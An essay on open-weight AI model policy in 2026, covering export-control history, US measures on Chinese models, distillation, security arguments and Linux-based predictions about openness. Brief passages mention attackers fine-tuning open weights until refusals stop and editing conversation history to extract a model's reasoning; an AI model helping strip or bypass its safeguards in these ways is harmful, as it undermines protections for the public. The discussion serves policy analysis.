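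Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed an arms dealer's licence, and in 1995 he sued. A district judge ruled that source code is speech. In May 1999 a federal appeals court also sided with him, ruling by two votes to one that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on publication, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no adequate way to challenge their decisions in court. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear *Bernstein v. United States*, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

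The new rules, issued in January 2000, let people publish open encryption source code online if they sent the government a copy or a link. Companies could export most consumer products with keys of any length after a single review.

The controls failed partly because encryption programs were small and programmers anywhere could write them from published research. A 1999 George Washington University survey counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries. American companies complained that they were losing sales, and online shops needed strong encryption. The lawsuits added to the pressure. But before the controls failed, they kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for years.

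Controls on AI models could work better before release, because few organisations can afford the chips to train a leading model, whereas one person could write PGP. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. The free-speech case for weights is also weaker than the case for Bernstein's program, because people do not read weights to exchange ideas. A publisher could not easily print them either, since Meta's Muse Spark Open would fill more than 160 million pages at 5,000 weights to a page. But once the weights are online, a government has much the same problem as it had with PGP.

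### American policy in 2026

Until 2026, Democratic and Republican administrations mostly left open weights alone or encouraged them. In July 2024, the Biden administration reported that it saw no immediate need to restrict them, according to Fortune (2024). A year later, President Trump's AI plan encouraged developers to release open models, The Jerusalem Post reported.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order on testing advanced models before release. The director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order does not authorise the government to require a licence to release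 a model.

Testing before release is especially important for an open-weight model because nobody can recall it if a later test goes badly. But on 4 August officials showed companies a framework that covered only closed models. It also stated that nothing in it restricted open models after release, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so companies that officials had not invited could not read it.

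Officials were already reconsidering, and told industry representatives the same day that they might include open models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models that matched the best closed ones.

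A voluntary American scheme was never likely to reach Chinese developers, who make many of the best open models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. But officials were also discussing separate measures against Chinese models:

- In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence to use their models.
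- The administration also considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.
- In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could impose sanctions on the developers.
- In late August the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models, according to Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*.
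- In November officials discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service.

Zhou (2026) wrote in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that no Chinese developer had been put on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October. In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, but which later cost billions to remove. The committee acknowledged that the United States lacks an open-weight model that can compete on both price and performance, and its first recommendation was to build one.

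The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A company that runs Qwen on its own computers does not depend on Alibaba to keep it working, and can replace the model more easily than a carrier can replace its equipment. But a model may have flaws that ordinary tests miss, which is one of the committee's concerns. The committee also found that much use of Chinese models is hard to track, so a ban would be hard to enforce.

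The government has acted more firmly on chips. In November it issued rules restricting remote access to advanced American chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). These rules can slow the training of new models but don't affect weights that people have already downloaded.

### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A developer distils a rival's model by sending it many questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. If the developer then publishes its weights, anyone can download a model with some of the closed model's abilities. In July a White House official, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot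 of distilling Anthropic's models to train Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

Distillation is not illegal in itself, and Meta used it to make Muse Glimmer from its own closed model. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of their models' answers to build competitors. Henderson and Lemley think such terms are even harder to enforce than bans on harmful uses. The companies probably don't own copyright in the answers, and a customer can pass the answers to somebody who never accepted the terms. A judge might also have little sympathy for a company that had trained its models on other people's web pages.

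American companies have turned to technical defences. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation because attackers could use such edits to extract the model's reasoning.

People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official as saying that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. The House committee agrees with the American official, while Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. None of these sources is neutral, and outsiders cannot check the claims because the developers keep their training data secret. But DeepSeek published a training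 method for R1 that other researchers have used successfully, so copying American models cannot explain all the progress.

### The security case for closed weights

Suppose a model can break into a hospital's computers. If the model is closed, its developer can watch for misuse, block an attacker's account and fix a faulty safeguard for everyone. If the weights are public, an attacker can run the model privately and fine-tune it until it stops refusing. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that developers of open models therefore need a different margin of safety before release.

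Some open models already perform almost as well as closed ones in sensitive areas. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

Keeping weights closed can be useful even if open models eventually catch up. Epoch AI estimates that open models lag closed ones in hacking ability by six to seven months, which gives defenders that long to use closed models to find and repair flaws before everyone has the same tools. Defenders would lose this head start if the leading companies published their weights immediately.

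Supporters of open weights reply that a model should be judged by how much risk it adds. Attackers can already use older open models, search engines and closed models whose safeguards they bypass. If a new open model adds little to these, keeping it closed does little to protect people. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that the added risk is still unclear. The supporters' argument is a good one for releasing most models, but it does not apply to a model that gives attackers an ability they could not get elsewhere.

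A ban in one country may also hurt the wrong people. If the United States banned open weights, law-abiding American companies would lose access to them, while attackers could still download Chinese models. The history of PGP supports this argument. The argument is weaker against an agreement between the United States and China, because few developers elsewhere can train comparable models.

Closed models also give a small number of companies power over everyone who depends on them. A company can raise its prices, cut off a customer or change a model without explanation, and a government can pressure a few companies more easily than thousands of users. In an open letter, Microsoft (2026) argues that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying for the most expensive ones. Many of these benefits would remain if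 developers withheld only the most dangerous models, but the concern about power would persist because those models might also be the most capable.

These replies are strong enough reason to reject a general ban, which even Anthropic does not want. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He favours controls on chips, action against distillation and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed. The replies are much weaker arguments against tests before release, which would not affect most open models.

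Somebody would have to decide what counts as too dangerous. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. Experts may not easily agree on these thresholds. In a poll described by Björkegren (2026) in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, they were divided even on banning future open models that people could use to create weapons of mass destruction.

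Developers also have options between publishing a model's weights and keeping it entirely private, such as giving access to selected researchers, delaying a release or leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Researchers are working on safeguards that are harder to remove, but according to *Open Technical Problems*, these will probably resist only limited tampering, and private companies have little incentive to develop them.

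### Anthropic and OpenAI withhold cryptographic findings

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the Internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they said they had told the US government first and were withholding their methods. They did not name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

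The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that the British cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed the discovery was new and valid. The NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team, according to a New York Times report relayed by Digg. The companies' statement did not announce a pause.

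This looks much like the voluntary review of 1981, but the case for secrecy is stronger. Diffie and Hellman's work helped people protect their messages, whereas a method of breaking encryption already in use helps attackers until everyone has replaced that encryption. Researchers who find a flaw in a program often warn its maker privately and publish the details once it is fixed. Replacing encryption across the Internet takes far longer than fixing one program, so the two companies have a reason to wait. Meanwhile, outside cryptographers cannot check how serious the weaknesses are, and organisations do not know which of their systems to replace first.

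In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing research. She wrote that nobody can assume discoveries of weaknesses in encryption will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Two companies have already found such weaknesses separately, so a third may well do so before everyone has switched to safer encryption.

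## What does the software record predict for AI openness?

In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg predicted that AI would develop much as Linux had, with Llama leading the industry from 2025. Large companies had once spent heavily on closed versions of Unix, he wrote, and few people could imagine getting such advanced software any other way. Linux first attracted developers because it was cheap and they could change it, and it later became more capable and more secure than the closed versions.

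Llama did not lead the industry in 2025. But Linux needed about a decade to overtake commercial Unix, so one missed date does not refute the comparison. It rests on four premises:

- Many people adopt the open version because it is cheap and adaptable.
- They send back improvements, which accumulate.
- If the owner stops, other people can continue from the last open version.
- The last open version stays useful long enough to be worth continuing.

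People have certainly adopted open models, but the premises about improvements, forks and lasting value are much shakier.

### Do users improve open models?

In *From OSS to Open Source AI*, Ye and Zhou (2026) compared how people work together on software and on open models. Hugging Face stores each model in a repository, a folder with a recorded history of changes, as GitHub does for programs. Ye and Zhou collected nearly every model on Hugging Face and a similarly sized sample of software uploaded to GitHub since 2016, then removed the accounts they recognised as bots.

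| | Software on GitHub | Models on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 1,428,792 | 1,440,527 |
| Average number of commits (saved changes) | 1,464 | 10.65 |
| Median number of commits | 24 | 2 |
| Average number of issues or discussions | 35.94 | 0.20 |
| Average commits in the 10,000 most popular repositories | 2,363 | 21 |
| Most common subject of messages | Bug reports (42.7%) | Problems using the model (40.0%) |
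| Second most common | Suggestions (28.2%) | Evaluations of performance (22.3%) |

Ye and Zhou stress that software has, on average, over 100 times as much activity as models. A few enormous projects raise the averages, though, and the median software repository has only twelve times as many commits as the median model. The GitHub sample also seems to favour popular projects, since its median repository has 16 stars, which are GitHub's version of bookmarks. Comparing the 10,000 most popular repositories on each site largely avoids this bias, and software still has about 111 times as many commits in that comparison.

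A commit means something different on each site, though. Programmers typically commit many small changes to GitHub as they work, while a company trains a model on its own computers and uploads the finished file to Hugging Face. One of the ten practitioners Ye and Zhou interviewed described GitHub as a workshop and Hugging Face as a registry for finished models. Commit counts on Hugging Face are therefore low mainly because models are developed elsewhere.

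The figures on who makes the changes are more informative. For models published by organisations, 79.55 percent of the people who committed changes belonged to the organisation and 19.36 percent worked for Hugging Face. Everyone else made up 1.09 percent, although outsiders were about 91 percent of the people in the discussions. Ye and Zhou contrast this with an earlier study of company-owned software, in which outsiders made 56.7 percent of the commits. But that study counted commits rather than people, and outsiders' share of the work varies a great deal between company-owned projects. Outsiders did much of the work on Redis before its licence changed but hardly any on Elasticsearch, which open models resemble in this respect.

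The interviews help explain why. A Linux maintainer can usually read and accept two programmers' fixes for different faults. But when two teams fine-tune the same model, each may alter numbers throughout the file, so nobody can read the changes or be sure that both improvements will survive when combined. One interviewee pointed out that you cannot assign different layers of a model to independent groups. Another said it was nearly impossible to reproduce a training run exactly, which makes an outsider's improvement hard to check.

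Developers can partly solve this by merging models or by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that attaches to an unchanged model. But an adapter fits only the model it was made for, so the work does not carry over to the next release the way a fix to Linux does.

Improvements also spread through papers. DeepSeek's method for training R1 reached other developers this way without appearing in anyone's commits, so Ye and Zhou's data miss what may be the most important way open developers build on each other's work. Such sharing supports the Linux comparison, but only while companies publish their methods as well as their weights, and many now reveal less about their methods than they used to.

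### Can anyone fork a model?

Anyone can copy a model under a permissive licence, fine-tune it and release the result under a new name. But a software fork such as OpenTofu also develops new versions, and developing a new version of a model usually requires another large training run.

Training the largest version of Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, repeating the run would take about 26 million chip-hours and cost $53 million, not counting staff, data or failed attempts. It would produce a model as good as the best of 2024. A current model costs far more. One of Ye and Zhou's interviewees said their company had invested over $500 million in the previous year, 70 percent of it in computing.

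Outsiders can save money by continuing to train the old weights, but the old model's size and basic design limit what they can achieve. A model trained only on new material also tends to lose some of its earlier abilities. The original training data would help prevent this, but outsiders rarely have it.

Llama became a test case when Meta released its new flagship as a closed model in April 2026. Llama's users still had the old weights and a strong reason to want a successor, but the timeline of major open-weight models in Lambert's lecture lists no successor from anyone else.

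Most users of open models probably prefer to switch to another company's model. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studies r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers, and cites earlier research in which users moved from model to model as each new one beat the last. Forum members built datasets, tests and programs for running models, all of which remain useful when the models change. The Linux comparison fits the programs for running models well, because programmers can read, repair and fork them like any other open-source software. Meta lists several that can run its Muse Spark Open model, including vLLM and llama.cpp.

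For someone who only wants a good free model, switching to another company's model can be as useful as a fork, but only while another company keeps publishing. An owner also loses less by closing a model than by closing a program, because the model's last open version soon falls too far behind the new one to compete with it.

### Which companies publish their best models?

The software record still supports some predictions about AI companies. Anyone writing them in December 2026 already knows what happened from 2023 to 2026, so events in those years that fit a prediction are weaker evidence for it than conflicting events are against it.

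An obvious candidate is that *companies selling complements will stay open longer than companies selling access to models*, because they lose fewer sales by releasing. A practitioner told Ye and Zhou that start-ups were unlikely to publish their models because "the model itself is all they have". Here is how eleven well-known developers treated their leading models at the start of December 2026:

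| | Published the weights | Kept the weights closed |
|---|---|---|
| Earned most of their money elsewhere | Amazon, Nvidia | Alibaba, Google, Meta |
| Mainly sold access to models or related services | DeepSeek, Mistral, Moonshot, Z.ai | Anthropic, OpenAI |

Four of the six access sellers published their leading model, but only two of the five others did. The sample is small, and DeepSeek is hard to classify because a hedge fund owns it, but the prediction still fails in this simple form.

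Amazon is the best recent example in its favour. It rents out computers and designs chips, and Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*, reports that Amazon designed Ergo together with one of those chips. The company also said customers had asked for an open-weight model from an American company. But a cloud company can profit from open models without publishing its own. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the companies whose services distributed Meta's model. Google can earn money from customers who run Muse Spark Open and still keep its best Gemini model closed.

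The table better fits a second prediction, that *trailing companies will open their models and leading companies will close them*. A company with the best model can charge a high price for it. A company that is behind gives up less by releasing its weights, and free weights bring it attention and put pressure on the leader's prices. Netscape published its browser's source code while it was losing to Microsoft, and Sun opened Solaris as Linux took its customers.

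Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have led for most of the time since 2023, and all three keep their best models closed. The companies that publish theirs are behind. Björkegren compared 23 open and 24 closed releases up to August 2025 and found that the open ones were typically further from the best model available at the time. In October 2026, Lambert wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without new models from Meta and the start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western open-weight model. Meta and Reflection, both American, had reason to try to catch up by publishing their models.

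Alibaba is an exception, because it trails but keeps its best model closed. Companies that release open models may also trail partly because they earn less from models they give away.

Moonshot could provide a better test. In Amazon's (2026) comparison, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 77.9 percent of the problems in DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved 75.2 percent. On a test of scientific work, Kimi scored 35.7 percent and Claude scored 70.2 percent, so Moonshot is still well behind in some areas. If it takes a clear overall lead, its investors will have a much stronger reason to want the next model closed.

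### Older models and stricter terms

A company may keep its smaller and older models open but not its best ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's small Gemma models and Meta's Muse Spark Open fit this pattern. Each competed only weakly with what its company was selling.

This prediction was fitted to those releases after the fact, so they are poor evidence for it. It is also too broad, since OpenAI has never published the weights of GPT-3 or GPT-4, and Anthropic has not published those of its small or old models. A company loses less by releasing an old model, but it still needs something to gain. The prediction works better for new, small models than for old flagships.

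MongoDB's history suggests that *licence terms will tighten as other companies earn more from hosting open models*. Hosting is already a large business. Fireworks, which runs other companies' models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That is twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March.

Lambert describes several licences that respond to this. Companies that sell access to Kimi K3 or Muse Spark Open need a separate agreement once they pass a $20 million threshold, and MiniMax sets its threshold at $20 million a year. Meta's earlier Llama licence had restricted only a few very large companies, so an ordinary hosting company could sell access to Llama freely. Meta began restricting hosting companies in the same year it started selling access itself.

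Some other developers have loosened their licences or kept them permissive. Google's terms for its earlier Gemma models allowed it to restrict their use remotely, but it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. DeepSeek kept the permissive MIT licence and raised its prices instead. Google's decision is only weak evidence against the prediction, because it earns little from hosting Gemma, but DeepSeek's is strong evidence. Z.ai became stricter, though apparently not because of hosting revenue. It released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, then required very large companies to pass a security review before using GLM-5.3.

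Competition may limit how far developers can tighten licence terms, because a hosting company that dislikes one model's licence can offer a different model. Tighter terms may also be hard to enforce.

### Promises without a single owner

Linux suggests that openness lasts when no single owner can reverse it. AI offers little evidence for or against this, because one company usually trains a model and controls all the rights in it.

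BLOOM is a partial exception. In 2022, more than a thousand researchers in a collaboration called BigScience trained this large language model on a French public supercomputer. BLOOM remains open, but the collaboration did not train a successor. Shared control could protect what BigScience had released without providing the money for another training run.

Ai2 shows that a single owner can also stay open. According to Lambert, who helped build Ai2's Olmo model, Ai2 released fully open generations of it in February 2024, November 2024 and November 2025. Ai2 is a non-profit institute that does not need to sell Olmo, so it is more like CERN than Linux.

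The clearest comparison is within Meta. In 2022 it handed PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, but kept control of its own models. When Meta turned to closed models in 2026, PyTorch stayed open. This shows only that moving a project to a foundation still works for software, not that it would work for AI models.

The table gives each prediction a test that could prove it wrong at the end of 2028. It also shows whether someone could have drawn the prediction from the software record before 2023.

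| Prediction | Available before 2023? | What would refute it by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers of complements stay open longer | Yes, from Lerner and Tirole's work | Access sellers still publish their leading models at least as often |
| Trailing companies open, leading ones close | Yes, from Netscape and Sun | A company leads the main combined indexes for six months and publishes each leading model within a month of launch |
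| Small and old models stay open, the best do not | Only loosely | OpenAI, Google and Meta publish their best models at launch, or go two years without publishing any model |
| Terms tighten as hosting grows | Yes, from MongoDB and Redis | The hosting business doubles, while Moonshot, Meta and MiniMax drop their revenue thresholds |
| Openness lasts without a single owner | Yes, from Linux | Several organisations that jointly control a model close its next version |

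### Why capable weights may remain available anyway

A person who wants an open model needs only one company to keep publishing. Six companies in the earlier table publish their leading models. If each has an even chance of stopping within three years, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all six stop is 1 in 64.

The decisions are not really independent. If the Chinese government told DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai to stop, for example, only three companies would remain, and the chance that those three also stopped would be 1 in 8. Even if one company continued, its model might be a poor replacement. In Amazon's comparison, Ergo solved 74.2 percent of the DeepSWE problems and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra solved 3.7 percent.

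Supporters of this more hopeful forecast give reasons to expect new developers to replace those that close their models. Training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper. ChinaTalk expects the leading Chinese companies to close their best models, but thinks distillation may still let others produce slightly weaker ones relatively cheaply. Governments can also fund open models, as Switzerland did with Apertus. However, ChinaTalk thinks it very unlikely that China will spend the billions needed to keep its best models open.

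Rivalry between states may encourage openness in ways other than direct funding. American customers want an alternative to Chinese models, which gives companies such as Amazon a reason to supply one. Mozilla notes that by September 2026 the US government had debated a ban on open weights and declined to impose it.

Some forecasts go further and expect open models to catch up completely. In *Prediction*, Dborin (June 2026) extended a line through two years of scores on one index and projected that the gap would reach zero on 3 December. He was half joking, and when he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, he found an almost constant lag of just under five months. The steady lag was the better guide, since on 3 December the best open-weight model was still about three months behind on the related index that Raschka used.

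There is a strong case that companies will keep releasing capable open models, if "capable" means about as good as the best closed model of several months earlier. This is compatible with all five predictions, because other companies can replace those that close their models. But it gives users little protection if they need a particular company to keep releasing open models, or if a single government decision stops several companies at once.

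### Would security end releases whatever the economics?

The opposing forecast is that models will become too dangerous to publish, and that profits and competition will then no longer affect the decision. A serious attack using an open model could quickly lead governments to ban publication or companies to stop it themselves.

So far, security concerns have changed releases more than they have stopped them. Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro without material on cyberattacks and then released it, which suggests that companies may keep publishing models without some dangerous abilities. People could restore some of those abilities by fine-tuning, though.

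The leading companies' behaviour cannot settle whether economics or security matters more, because both give them a reason to keep their best models closed. The behaviour of trailing companies is more informative. If security matters more, they should all stop publishing their models at roughly the same level of danger, whatever they sell. If economics matters more, each should stop as it gets closer to the lead or finds more paying customers, so they should stop at different levels of danger. The releases up to December 2026 fit the economic explanation better, but no company had yet published a model as capable as the best closed ones in every dangerous area. The security forecast is mostly about models that have not been published, so its supporters can fairly say its main test is still to come.

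### Who gains from open models?

If AI does follow Linux, it might serve developers more than users. Kelkar thinks this happened with free software, though he does not call it a betrayal. Early computer users often wrote their own programs, so source code gave them real control. Later, most users could not program, and open source became mainly a better way for developers to work.

Open models could therefore look successful by download counts while giving the public little control. Airbnb, for example, can change the Qwen model it uses for customer service, move it to different servers or replace it, but a guest disputing a refund with the chatbot can't. The buyer of a Vizio television is in much the same position, because the television runs Linux but rejects modified versions of it.

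Open weights may help non-programmers more than open source code did. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without any signal. Someone else had to build the program, but once installed it works without a company's servers. The r/LocalLLaMA members whom Lee and colleagues studied valued similar things, including privacy and a model that would not change without warning. Many cared more about these than about whether a release met a formal definition of open source.

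But most users still depend on a few developers' choices. The Open Source Initiative reports that about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face. If a developer leaves a language out of one of those models or trains it to avoid a subject, thousands of products may have the same limitation.

How well open models have done by the end of 2026 therefore depends on whom they were meant to help. Developers who build on them have done well, since they can choose among several strong models and adapt them cheaply. Other users have gained when a model runs on a device they control, but much less when a company runs it for them. Researchers who study why models behave as they do have gained least, because they need training data and methods that most developers of open-weight models do not release.
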